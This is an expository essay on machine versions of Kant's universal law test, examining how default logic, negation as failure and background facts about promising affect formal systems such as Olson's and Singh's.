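# Defeasible reasoning and background knowledge in machine versions of Kant's universal law test

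## The universal law test and two kinds of logic

The Formula of Universal Law is the first of several versions Immanuel Kant gave of the categorical imperative, the single principle from which he thought every moral duty follows. To apply it, a person takes the principle behind a planned action and checks whether that principle could be a law for everyone. The formula appeals to some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build programs capable of moral judgment, largely because it contains no list of forbidden acts. Many such programs start from rules like "do not harm", which people have to write beforehand and then patch to allow for cases such as a surgeon cutting into a willing patient. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) offers a logic for Kant's test to reduce that work. People still have to supply facts about the world beforehand, such as how lenders treat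 promises, and most facts of that kind have exceptions.

### Maxims and the false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant permits an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can "at the same time will" to become a universal law. A few lines later he restates this as a requirement to act as if the maxim were, through the agent's will, to become a universal law of nature. He uses the restatement in his examples, probably because it helps the reader picture the universal-law world, in which everyone acts on the maxim as reliably as stones fall.

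A maxim is the principle on which an agent actually acts, as opposed to the law on which it ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives it three parts: a type of act, the type of circumstance in which the agent will do it, and the agent's purpose in doing it. Olson leaves out the circumstances, arguing that an agent free to write any circumstances it likes into a maxim can tailor the maxim until it passes the test. The purpose is harder to leave out, because Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, treats the formula as a test of whether an agent's reasons are sufficient. For her, a bare policy such as "kill any newborn under six pounds" is not yet a proper maxim, because it gives no reason for the killing that could be tested.

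In Kant's best-known example, a man badly needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date. His maxim is roughly that when he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although he knows he never will. Kant argues that if this maxim became a universal law, nobody would believe such promises any more, and people would laugh at them as "vain pretense". The law would make both the promise and the man's purpose in making it impossible.

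Modern readers often lay this reasoning out as a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, has four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Recast it as a law of nature that governs all rational agents.
3. Ask whether a world with that law is even conceivable.
4. If it is, ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim there.

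A maxim that fails step 3 produces a contradiction in conception, and the agent has a perfect duty not to act on it, which allows no exceptions to suit the agent's inclinations. The false promise fails at this step. A maxim that passes step 3 but fails step 4 produces a contradiction in the will, and the agent has an imperfect duty to adopt some end and pursue it sometimes and to some extent. Kant's example is a comfortable man who decides never to help anyone. Kant grants that the human race could survive under such a law, but the man will at some point need help, and by willing the law he would rob himself of the hope of getting it.

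### What kind of contradiction

In the loan example, Kant says that universalizing the maxim would make both the promise and its end impossible. Commentators disagree about which impossibility his argument depends on, and Korsgaard sorts their answers into three readings.

On the logical reading, the act itself becomes inconceivable. If everyone in need makes false promises to repay, lenders stop accepting them and the practice of promising to repay dies out. Imagining the maxim as a law therefore means imagining a world in which people make such promises and no such promises exist. Korsgaard's main complaint is that this reading works only for acts that depend on a convention. She considers a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Everyone could act on it without logical impossibility, because killing depends only on the laws of nature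 and remains possible however common it becomes.

On the teleological reading, a maxim fails the test if universalizing it would conflict with a purpose that belongs to nature or to a harmonious system of human purposes. Promising, on this view, exists to create trust, and it would do this poorly if everyone made false promises. The reading fits some of Kant's language well, especially his argument against suicide, where self-love, a feeling whose function is to further life, would by law destroy life. Korsgaard objects that the agent may not care about the purpose in question. Someone contemplating suicide has no plans that depend on a healthy instinct for self-preservation, so the failure of that instinct doesn't conflict with anything the person wills.

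Korsgaard defends the practical reading, in which the contradiction is between the universal law and the agent's own purpose. If everyone acted on the maxim, the act would no longer achieve what the agent wants from it. False promises bring in money only because lenders believe them, and lenders believe them only because most promises are honest. The man's maxim rests on means-end reasoning (if you want ready cash, make a false promise), and by willing the maxim as a law he wills a world in which that reasoning is false. Since the purpose is his own, nobody has to bring in a value from outside. The reading also covers at least some natural acts. In an example that Olson adapts from Korsgaard, a candidate murders a rival to get a job and hold it securely. If every candidate did the same, the murderer could expect to be the next victim.

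Kleingeld (2017) offers another reading in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*. She points out that Kant writes of maxims and wills that contradict *themselves*, whereas the practical reading, at least for contradictions in the will, finds a contradiction between the universalized maxim and something else. She emphasizes the words "at the same time". The borrower wills that he get money by a false promise and, at the same time, wills a law under which no one can get money that way. Those two volitions contradict each other directly, in the ordinary sense of willing something and its opposite.

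The practical reading is useful to a programmer because it specifies what the program has to derive from the universal law and its other premises, namely that the act does not bring about the purpose. Olson adopts this reading for a different reason, which is that it handles hard cases such as violent acts without a special kind of contradiction or assumptions about natural purposes. But both readings need some background fact, that is, a premise about the world other than the maxim and the test itself, to get from the maxim to a verdict. Kleingeld's contradiction appears only if we grant that a law of false promising would stop people from getting loans this way, and the logical reading needs the premise that practices cease to exist when everybody violates their rules. How a logic treats such premises therefore matters a good deal on either reading.

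### What happens when premises are added

Classical logic, the kind that mathematicians use in proofs, is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion. Write Σ ⊢ φ for "φ follows from the set of premises Σ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states the property as follows:

If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, for any further premises Σ′.

A conclusion follows classically when it is true in every possible situation that makes all the premises true. Adding premises can only rule out some of these situations, so the conclusion stays true in the rest. This suits mathematics, where a theorem should stay proved.

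Everyday reasoning works differently. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, because birds usually do. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they take the conclusion back, though they still believe that Tweety is a bird. Their first conclusion was not a mistake, because it was reasonable given what they knew then. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic or defeasible.

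Suppose we express the example in classical logic, with the strict rule that all birds fly. From "Tweety is a bird" it follows that Tweety flies. Now add that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. By monotonicity the premises still entail that Tweety flies, but they now also entail that Tweety does not fly. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every sentence. Contradictory background facts would therefore make the universal law test useless, because the test forbids a maxim when a contradiction follows, and the machine would forbid every maxim, including a maxim of keeping one's promises. For this reason, Olson requires the facts that describe the world to be consistent.

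The obvious repair is to write the exceptions in: all birds that are not abnormal fly. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, explain why this does not get far, using the rule that university professors teach. The list of possible exceptions is hard, perhaps impossible, to complete. Even with a complete list, one could apply the rule to Professor Jones only after proving that she is *not* an exception, and usually nobody has the information to prove that. What people actually do is conclude that she teaches as long as they know nothing to the contrary, and withdraw the conclusion if they learn, say, that she chairs her department and that chairs do not teach. "Lenders believe a person who promises to repay" is a rule of the same kind. (Kant's refusal to allow exceptions is a separate matter, since it concerns duties. The facts from which a program derives those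 duties may have as many exceptions as facts usually do.)

### Defaults and extensions

One of the earliest and most influential logics for such rules is default logic. The computer scientist Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, took conclusions that rest on a default to be beliefs which later observations may modify or overturn. A default in his system has three parts, which logicians write like this:

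prerequisite : justification / conclusion

Under a default rule, one draws the conclusion if the prerequisite holds and the justification is consistent with what one accepts. "Birds usually fly" becomes Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x). The justification and the conclusion are the same here, as they are in most defaults, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* calls such defaults normal. A default theory is a pair (D, W), where D is a set of defaults and W is a set of ordinary sentences that one takes as certain.

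The phrase "consistent with what one accepts" creates a difficulty, because what one accepts depends in turn on which defaults one has applied. Reiter solves this by guessing a set of sentences S and then checking it. He discards every default whose justification S contradicts and treats each remaining default as an ordinary rule of inference. Γ(S) is the set of everything that follows from W using those rules. If Γ(S) equals S, then S is an extension of the theory, meaning one acceptable set of conclusions.

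A small theory shows what this can lead to. Brewka and colleagues work through one about a professor who also chairs a department, and the same pattern fits a borrower, b. Let W contain two facts, Promises(b) and Bankrupt(b): b has promised to repay a loan, and b has gone bankrupt before. Write Believed(x) for "the lender believes x", and let D contain two defaults:

Promises(x) : Believed(x) / Believed(x)

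Bankrupt(x) : ¬Believed(x) / ¬Believed(x)

Lenders normally believe people who promise to repay, and they normally do not believe people who have gone bankrupt. Reiter proved that every extension consists of W, the conclusions of some of the defaults, and whatever follows logically from them, so with these two defaults there are only four candidates to check.

| Candidate S: the consequences of W plus ... | Defaults left after checking against S | Does Γ(S) equal S? |
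|---|---|---|
| nothing further | both, and together they yield a contradiction | no |
| Believed(b) | only the default about promises | yes |
| ¬Believed(b) | only the default about bankruptcy | yes |
| both Believed(b) and ¬Believed(b) | neither, since S contradicts everything | no |

The theory therefore has two extensions. In one the lender believes b, and in the other the lender does not.

A credulous reasoner picks one extension and accepts everything in it. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share. In this case, the skeptical reasoner accepts that b has promised and has gone bankrupt, but concludes nothing about whether the lender believes b. Brewka and colleagues use "credulous" slightly differently. They count a sentence as a credulous consequence if at least one extension contains it, so Believed(b) and ¬Believed(b) both qualify, although no single extension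 contains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that credulous reasoning suits practical decisions, where a person surveys the options and then chooses among them on other grounds, and that skeptical reasoning suits deciding what to believe.

Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one default. If "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are both defaults, Reiter's definition gives two extensions for Tweety the penguin, just as it does for b. Most people would say that the rule about penguins should win, because penguins are a specific kind of bird. Logicians call this the specificity principle, and it has to be added to the basic system. It does not help with b, because neither group, people who promise or people who are bankrupt, contains the other. A default theory may also have no extension. One example is a theory consisting only of a default that lets one conclude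 *a* as long as not-*a* is consistent. Applying the default removes the ground for applying it, while leaving it unapplied violates the rule.

### Negation as failure

Many programs use a simpler device, called negation as failure, to reason from missing information. They treat the failure to prove a statement as proof that it is false. For example, if someone asks an airline database whether there is a direct flight from Detroit to Bologna and the program finds none, it answers no, even though nobody entered the fact that there is no such flight. This inference rests on the closed-world assumption, which is that the database contains all the relevant facts. The inference is nonmonotonic, because adding such a flight to the database would reverse the answer. Answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which a solver computes the stable sets of conclusions of rules with exceptions,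 also relies on negation as failure. So do some treatments of the frame problem, the problem of how to state what an action leaves unchanged.

Kant's test contains something very like it. In Olson's system a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law, given the facts about the world. Olson adds negation as failure explicitly, so a maxim that the program cannot prove permissible counts as impermissible. But permission already depends on the absence of a derivable contradiction, and this makes the two verdicts behave differently. If the search for a contradiction uses a monotonic logic, a maxim that yields one stays forbidden whatever facts are added later. A permitted maxim can still become forbidden, because a new fact may supply the missing step in a contradiction. Without any facts about lenders, the program will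 permit the false promise, much as a search of an empty timetable will find no flights to Bologna.

In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end, and no general method can always detect that it won't. A machine can therefore confirm that a maxim is forbidden more easily than that it is permitted. Default logic with the full first-order language is harder still. Brewka and colleagues note that a conclusion may follow from a default theory even though no algorithm can establish that it does. Practical systems have to restrict the language.

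Defaults also make a prohibition revisable. If the machine derives "lenders would not believe the promise" by default, later information can remove the contradiction. Korsgaard mentions that people in a world of false promises might find some other way to ensure repayment, and a machine given information about one would have to recheck whether the borrower's plan fails. Conflicting defaults may leave two extensions, one in which lenders in the universal-law world believe the promise and one in which they do not. A credulous machine picks one extension and forbids or permits the maxim accordingly. A skeptical machine derives no contradiction, so if it treats the lack of one as permission, its caution about the facts leads it to permit the maxim.

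Using only strict rules would be simpler, and Olson's proof against the false promise does this. One of its premises is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. As a strict rule, this is untrue of any society in which people lend money. Olson acknowledges this, citing the philosopher Thomas Powers's 2006 proposal for a Kantian machine, and says that promising survives occasional defeats, which the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express. A default could express them, but new information may then overturn the verdict. Which of these logics does a machine need to run Kant's test, and what must its builders first tell it about the world?

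## Why a maxim alone yields no contradiction

A program with no background knowledge about the world can still carry out the mechanical part of Kant's test, which is to rewrite a maxim as a law for everyone and search for a contradiction. But it won't find a contradiction in the case of the false promise.

### A consistent world of false promises

In Olson's example, the borrower, Karli, wants money to travel. Her maxim is to get it by making a false promise to a friend, Jan. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

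Sentences are consistent in classical logic if at least one situation, called a model, makes them all true. Suppose that Karli and Jan are the only people in the world. Both want to travel, each falsely promises to repay the other, and each gets the money. The universal law holds in this world, and Karli acts on her maxim successfully. If Karli also wills exactly what is true there, she never wills both a thing and its opposite. So she can will the maxim and its universal law together without contradiction.

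This world may seem absurd because Jan would surely not lend to Karli if everybody lied about repaying, but the program contains no such fact about lenders. In the program, "false promise" is only a label. If we replaced it everywhere with "whistle", the law would be that everyone who wants travel money whistles to somebody, and the logic would be the same.

Two of Olson's facts together rule the model out. A promise brings in money only if the hearer believes it, and people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. With only the first fact, Jan may be so trusting that she believes promises everyone breaks, and with only the second, she disbelieves Karli but may hand over the money anyway.

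Olson also includes a third fact, that somebody besides Karli wants travel money, so that the universal law applies to another person. The proof does not need this fact, because in willing her own maxim Karli already wills a world that contains one false promise, her own. By the second fact, nobody in such a world believes promises. The contradiction therefore follows from the maxim and the two facts about belief, without the universal law. Olson's murder example does not have this problem, because Karli's plan to kill a rival for a job puts her in danger only if others act on the same maxim. Builders could detect the difference by running the test again without the universal law. If the contradiction remains, it does not depend on universalizing.

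A few maxims yield a contradiction with almost no background facts. Suppose someone plans to be the only person who uses a certain shortcut, in order to get to work early. If even two people have that purpose, the universal law requires each of them to be the only one using the shortcut, which is impossible. But this maxim seems harmless, so the test appears to reject it wrongly.

### The charge of empty formalism

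Philosophers noticed the problem long before anyone tried to program the test. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), Hermann Andreas Pistorius raised it in a 1786 review of the *Groundwork*, arguing that the categorical imperative is an "empty formalism" and needs a prior conception of the good. G. W. F. Hegel made the same charge in 1802 and returned to it in section 135 of *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821). There he argues, for example, that a world without property contains no contradiction, and that theft contradicts something only if we already assume that property should exist and that people should respect it.

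Most scholars take the charge seriously. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an overwhelming consensus that the formula fails as a procedure for sorting right actions from wrong ones. Critics have produced innocent maxims that fail the test and bad ones that pass. As Bagnoli notes, Korsgaard concedes that murder for revenge yields no contradiction in conception even on the practical reading. Scholars agree less about whether Hegel's objection itself succeeds. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, compares Kantians and Hegelians to two heavyweight boxers, neither of whom can land the knock-out blow.

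Kantians reply that the test presupposes practices such as promising and does not have to create them. A world without promises is not contradictory, and a person who never relied on promises could will such a world, but Karli cannot, because she plans to get money by having someone believe her promise. Hegel is right that a contradiction needs something to contradict, but here that something is Karli's own plan, so nobody has to add the premise that promising is good. This reply applies Korsgaard's practical reading to Hegel's objection.

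The reply works well for promising, where the agent depends on the practice that the law would destroy, but it covers only some cases of theft. Someone who steals a bicycle in order to own it needs other people to respect ownership, while someone who steals a loaf to eat on the spot does not. The test needs a further fact to forbid the second maxim, perhaps that bakers stop baking when everybody steals bread.

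So the reply concedes that a maxim and its universal law are not enough, and the dispute is over what to add. Hegel thinks a value is needed, but in the case of promising, the missing piece seems to be ordinary information about how lenders behave. Olson takes the second view, and says only that the logic can evaluate maxims if it is given enough non-normative background knowledge.

### Powers and the vacuous test

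Powers (2005) raises the same difficulty in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, when considering a program that sorts planned actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking the maxim for consistency. Powers worries that this test may be vacuous because it would "do no more than forbid obviously contradictory maxims of action". For example, it would reject a maxim of repaying a loan by never repaying it, but people can see that contradiction without a machine. Powers suggests adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, and notes that the resulting inferences may be nonmonotonic.

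A year later, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, considered three views of how the categorical imperative works. The first is mere consistency, which the abstract of the 2011 reprint describes as "straightforward deductions of actions from facts". The second adds commonsense practical reasoning, using nonmonotonic logic, and the third aims at coherence, using a logic similar to that of belief revision. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) summarize the first view in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, the builder constructs a moral theory for individual maxims and maps each maxim to a category such as forbidden or permissible, and a suitable tool is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They add that Powers considered all three views only in the abstract, without proposing an implementation.

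Even the first view, as the abstract describes it, starts from facts. A machine of this kind will never have all the facts that might matter, so it is important to know what it concludes when some are missing.

### Why only permissions can change

Olson's rule for permission makes it possible to answer this exactly. Write Γ for the facts, M for the maxim, and W(M) for the statement that the agent wills both M and its universal law. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, and ⊬ means "does not entail". For any consistent Γ, the rule is:

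M is permissible given Γ if and only if Γ ∪ {W(M)} ⊬ ⊥.

A maxim that is not permissible is forbidden. Assume that all the facts are strict, and that the search for a contradiction uses only classical logic and Olson's rules about willing and causing, which are also monotonic. New information can then turn "permitted" into "forbidden" but never the reverse. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that M is forbidden given Γ. Then there is a derivation of ⊥ from Γ ∪ {W(M)}.
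2. Let Γ′ be any consistent set of facts that includes all of Γ. Every premise of the derivation is also in Γ′ ∪ {W(M)}, so the same derivation still works, and M is forbidden given Γ′.
3. To show that a permission can be lost, one example is enough. If Γ is empty, the world of Karli and Jan shows that W(M) yields no contradiction, so the false promise is permitted. If Γ′ contains the two facts about belief, a contradiction follows and the false promise is forbidden.

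Permission is therefore nonmonotonic, although every step in the search for a contradiction is classical. Revisable verdicts do not require default logic.

A machine might forbid Karli's maxim and then receive the information that Jan lends against collateral. If Karli leaves a watch worth more than the loan, Jan will lend whether or not she believes the promise. A person would probably reconsider the verdict, since the plan might now work even in a world of false promises. But the machine still has the strict rule that promises bring in money only when somebody believes them. If the new information is compatible with that rule, the old derivation still works and the maxim stays forbidden. If it contradicts the rule, Γ becomes inconsistent and Olson's definition no longer applies. Adding information will not lift the prohibition in either case, so someone has to delete or weaken the rule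 about belief.

The same holds for obligations, because Olson defines an obligation to do something for a purpose as a prohibition on omitting it for that purpose. Learning additional strict facts may give the machine new duties, but can never remove old ones.

The proof depends on keeping the verdicts out of the search. If the machine could use the permissibility of one maxim as a premise for prohibiting another, a new fact might remove the permission and therefore the prohibition that rested on it.

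Olson's added default, which forbids whatever the machine cannot prove permissible, does nothing about missing facts. Under the rule, a maxim is provably permissible whenever no contradiction follows, so a machine with no facts about lenders can prove the false promise permissible, and the default never applies. The default turns the failure of a permission into a prohibition, a step that Olson's proofs need at the end. It could also make a real machine more careful when it runs out of time before it knows whether there is a contradiction. The machine has then failed to establish permission, so under the default it would forbid the maxim, whereas a machine that treated an unfinished search as proof of no contradiction would permit it.

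A machine would need a different rule to be cautious about missing facts. In prose, Olson follows the practical reading and asks whether the act would still achieve its purpose. Olson argues that surgery on a willing patient passes because it would still save lives if every surgeon acted this way. But the formal rule permits any act that produces no contradiction, so a machine that knew nothing about surgery would permit both this operation and one that kills every patient.

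A stricter rule could permit a maxim only if the facts and the universal law together *entail* that the act achieves its purpose. Leaving aside facts that contradict the universal law itself, this would reverse the asymmetry, and new facts could turn "forbidden" into "permitted" but not back. However, the machine would at first forbid nearly everything, including keeping a promise in order to stay on good terms with a friend. Builders have to decide whether they would rather have a machine that lacks relevant facts wrongly permit acts or wrongly forbid them.

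### The murderer at the door

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a working version of the test in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks formal proofs. For Singh, a maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. An agent wills the maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, the agent does A. Two further definitions express the practical reading:

- A maxim is *effective* for an agent if, in every world, the agent wills it if and only if G holds.
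- A maxim is *not universalizable* for an agent if, whenever everyone wills it, it is not effective for that agent.

Singh's version of the Formula of Universal Law prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. "Well-formed" is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." Singh added this condition after finding that the formula is inconsistent without it.

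One of Singh's test cases is the old problem of the murderer at the door. A murderer asks whether his intended victim is in your house, and she is. Critics say Kant's test forbids you to lie, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing people. Korsgaard replies that the murderer has to hide his intentions, so he must assume you do not know who he is. He therefore does not expect the lie that people tell murderers, and it would still work if everyone told it.

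To reproduce this argument, Singh gave Isabelle three commonsense assumptions: if the lie protects the victim, the murderer believes that she is not at home; people do not believe a statement that they take to be a lie; and when everyone acts on a maxim, people come to expect others to act on it. Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible without using any of them. The proof cites only the premises that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. In a code comment, Singh explains that the commonsense assumptions are "not strong enough to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar". Singh thus explains the permission only by the fact that nothing shows the lie would fail, whereas Korsgaard argues that it would still work.

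This result is odd because Isabelle's logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a theorem. A permission that depended on missing information could not be a theorem of such a logic, since adding the information could remove it. Isabelle must therefore have reached this result in some other way. (Singh does use a deontic logic in which an obligation can lapse when the context changes, and presents this as an answer to Powers's call for nonmonotonic reasoning. But only the obligation that holds in each context changes, while the theorems about those obligations remain.)

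Singh describes the proof that lying is prohibited as relying on a definition of lying and on the assumption that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. The proof cites neither. It relies on the condition that the maxim is well-formed, which as printed is much stronger than Singh's description of it. The condition requires "not (if C then G)" and "not (if C then the agent does A)" to be true in every world. In classical logic, these are true only where C holds, G does not hold and the agent does not do A. A maxim is therefore well-formed for an agent only if the agent never acts on it. This means there is no world in which everyone wills the maxim, so the condition for not being universalizable is trivially satisfied, and the formula prohibits the maxim whatever it is about. Taken literally, the published definitions would also prohibit the lie to the murderer.

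If the condition left open whether people act on the maxim, the result would depend on the assumption about trust. With that assumption, everyone would utter the falsehood, nobody would believe it, and a liar whose goal requires belief would fail. Without it, everyone might utter the falsehood and everyone might believe it, and the formula would give no reason to prohibit lying. It would give no reason to permit lying either, because Singh's formula, unlike Olson's rule, states only when a maxim is prohibited.

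## Facts about promising that tolerate exceptions

Singh and Olson both have to specify for the machine when people stop believing one another, and both use a strict rule. But trust among real people tolerates exceptions. Lenders go on lending even though some borrowers forget to pay and a few lie from the start. The second of Powers's three views, which adds commonsense practical reasoning to the universal law test, suits such facts.

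Dyoub and colleagues describe this view as using a logic such as Reiter's to capture conditions that defeat a maxim. Those conditions could be exceptions to the agent's own principle, as in lying to any lender who is not a friend. But Olson takes from Powers the remark that promising survives occasional defeats, which is about the practice of promising and therefore about the background facts. Olson's proof against the false promise shows why exceptions to those facts matter.

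### Olson's derivation

The proof uses three background facts, which Olson labels B1 to B3:

- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** If promising to repay causes someone to have travel money, then the person who hears the promise believes it.
- **B3:** If anyone believes a promise to repay, then nobody in that world makes false promises.

It also uses three rules about rational agents. By the *consistency* rule, an agent who wills something does not will its opposite. By the *closure* rule, if φ implies ψ, an agent who wills φ also wills ψ. By the *means* rule, a maxim of doing an act for a purpose implies that the act causes the purpose. The derivation then runs as follows:

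1. Karli wills the universal law that everyone who wills travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. By B1 another person wills travel money, so the law implies that at least one person makes a false promise. By closure, Karli wills this as well.
3. By B3, if anyone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. Karli therefore wills a world in which nobody believes them.
4. By B2, a promise that the hearer does not believe does not cause the speaker to have travel money. Karli therefore wills that no promise does so. This includes her own false promise to Jan, because Olson treats false promises as a kind of promise.
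5. By consistency, Karli does *not* will that her false promise causes her to have the money.
6. But Karli also wills her maxim, which by the means rule implies that her false promise causes her to have the money. By closure, she *does* will this.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so Olson's rule for permission makes the maxim impermissible.

The proof uses the universal law only to establish, in step 2, that one other person makes a false promise, because B3 needs only one. If a million people borrowed honestly and one lied, steps 3 to 6 would still follow.

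### One broken promise

Suppose the facts also include that Otto once made a false promise to his sister. Karli now has a better maxim, which is to sincerely promise to repay Jan in order to get travel money.

Whether Otto's lie affects Karli depends on the closure rule, which in Olson's notation lets us go from φ → ψ to Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ). The arrow between φ and ψ is the ordinary conditional of classical logic, which is true whenever ψ is true, whatever φ is. If ψ is an established fact, everything implies it, and anyone who wills anything wills ψ. Step 2 of Olson's own proof applies closure to a conditional that holds only because of B1, a particular fact about who wants travel money, so we can't dismiss this inference as a misuse of the rule.

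Otto's lie and B3 imply that nobody believes promises to repay. B2 then implies that Karli's honest promise does not cause her to have travel money. Since this is an established fact, closure implies that Karli wills it simply because she wills her maxim. Consistency then implies that she does not will that her promise causes her to have the money, but the means rule and closure imply that she does. Because of this contradiction, the machine forbids her to borrow honestly, and everyone else who wants travel money is in the same position. The proof uses neither the universal law nor B1.

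A builder could repair the closure rule by limiting it to conditionals that follow from logic, the rules about agents, and general facts like B2 and B3. The world that Karli wills would then not include Otto's lie. In that world, everyone who wants travel money could promise honestly and get it, so her maxim would pass.

Olson's logic needs some such limit on closure anyway. Suppose the facts record that Karli has no travel money yet. Under unrestricted closure, she wills that she has none. But her maxim implies that she acts and that the act works, so she must also will that she has some. The machine would classify as forbidden every maxim whose purpose is listed in the facts as not yet achieved. The logic cannot express that Karli lacks the money now and will have it later.

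The repair does not fix B3, so one liar still ends all trust in the world that Karli wills. B3 also causes a problem in the actual world. If the facts include both Otto's lie and one lender who believed a borrower, they contradict B3, and Olson's definition does not apply because it requires a consistent set of facts. An accurate record of almost any real society would include such a lie and such a lender.

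### Singh's convention of trust

Singh calls the corresponding assumption the "convention of trust". In words, its formula is:

For every statement t and every world w, if everyone in w utters t as a falsehood, then nobody in w believes t.

Singh explains his assumption by the fact that we tend to believe people only if they are trustworthy in the context, but the formula is much weaker. If even one person does not utter the falsehood, the formula's condition is false and it implies nothing about who believes what. In a group of a thousand speakers, a single liar makes a difference under Olson's B3, whereas the condition in Singh's assumption is met only if all thousand lie.

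A fact about universal lying may seem to be enough for Kant's test. The test always imagines that everyone acts on the maxim, so the fact applies exactly where the machine has to use it. It does not affect honest promising, however many people are like Otto. It also fits Singh's treatment of jokes, because a joker does not need anyone to believe the story, and jokes would still amuse people after a general loss of belief.

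The formula fits false promises badly, though, because it requires everyone to utter the *same* statement. Everyone could tell the lie "Sara is not at home", but Karli promises that Karli will repay Jan, and Otto promises that Otto will repay his sister. Even if every borrower lies, they do not all utter the same falsehood. Singh would need a version about kinds of statement. "Everyone" also includes the lenders, whereas Kant's law covers only people who need money. This difference does not show up in Singh's system, which treats the circumstances of a maxim as true or false for a whole world, so that either everyone is short of money or no one is.

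### A default theory of promising

In *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, Sesardić (2020) quotes Korsgaard's more moderate claim that promising works only if people "generally" make promises in good faith. A small default theory can express something close to this. *General* means that people who promise to repay loans are generally lying, and *Known* means that lenders know it. For any borrower x, *Secured(x)* means that x has left collateral, and *Paid(x)* means that the lender hands over the money. As before, each default has the form prerequisite : justification / conclusion.

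| Name | Default | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | General : Known / Known | If false promising is general, lenders normally know it. |
| Trust | Promises(x) : Believed(x) ∧ ¬(General ∧ Known) / Believed(x) | A lender normally believes a promise, unless false promising is general and known. |
| Distrust | Promises(x) ∧ General ∧ Known : ¬Believed(x) / ¬Believed(x) | If false promising is general and known, a lender normally does not believe a promise. |
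| Loan | Believed(x) : Paid(x) / Paid(x) | A lender who believes x normally pays. |
| Refusal | ¬Believed(x) : ¬Paid(x) ∧ ¬Secured(x) / ¬Paid(x) | A lender who does not believe x normally refuses, unless x has left collateral. |
| Security | Secured(x) : Paid(x) / Paid(x) | A lender who holds collateral normally pays. |

The defaults Trust and Refusal include their exceptions in their justifications. Ranking the defaults by priority would be another way to handle exceptions.

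The machine should work out what happens in the universal-law world without assuming that Karli's plan succeeds, and then compare the result with what she wills. If Paid(k), that she gets her money, follows, her maxim passes. If ¬Paid(k) follows, she wills both a purpose and a world in which she does not achieve it. This contradiction cannot appear within an extension, because in Reiter's logic consistent facts never lead to an inconsistent extension. An inconsistent set of conclusions would contradict the justification of every default, so no default could have helped to produce it. If a builder adds Paid(k) to the facts because Karli wills it, Refusal does not apply, because its justification conflicts with the facts, and the machine does not detect that her plan would fail.

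Each of the following sets of facts has exactly one extension:

| World | Facts | Does the lender believe Karli? | Does Karli get the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Promises(k) | yes | yes |
| Actual world with one breach | Promises(k), FalsePromise(o) | yes | yes |
| Universal-law world | Promises(k), General | no | no |
| Universal-law world with collateral | Promises(k), General, Secured(k) | no | yes |

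Otto's lie changes nothing, because no default lets us infer General from one false promise. In the actual world, Karli gets the money whether or not she is honest, which is why false promises tempt people.

In the universal-law world, everyone who needs money makes false promises, so the facts include General. Knowledge then yields Known, which contradicts the justification of Trust. Trust therefore no longer applies, Distrust yields ¬Believed(k), and Refusal yields ¬Paid(k). The machine forbids the false promise. If Karli's maxim is instead to promise honestly, borrowers in its universal-law world are honest, so General is absent and she gets the money. The theory thus distinguishes the two maxims, even after Otto's lie.

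Sesardić would dispute nearly every line of this. He breaks Kant's argument into four inferences: if everyone adopts the maxim, there is no good reason to trust promises; everyone then believes that there is none; nobody trusts promises; and the practice of promising collapses. He gives counterexamples to all four. People who lie only when it serves their interests will still keep many promises, for instance repaying a small loan so that they can run off with a larger one. Even a law of nature is never known to everybody, and there will always be children who have not yet learned to be suspicious. A clever borrower may convince a lender that this particular promise is an exception. And a lender who trusts nobody may still lend if courts or threats will get the money back.

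These are strong objections to strict rules, but most of them are weaker against defaults. One trusting child refutes "all lenders know" but not "lenders normally know". Sesardić might answer that Kant said *no one* would believe such promises, and that a single gullible lender is enough for a borrower to will the law and still hope to succeed. The default theory gives up Kant's stronger claim. It supports only the conclusion that Karli's lender, Jan, will presumably refuse, which is enough to judge her plan until the machine learns something unusual about Jan.

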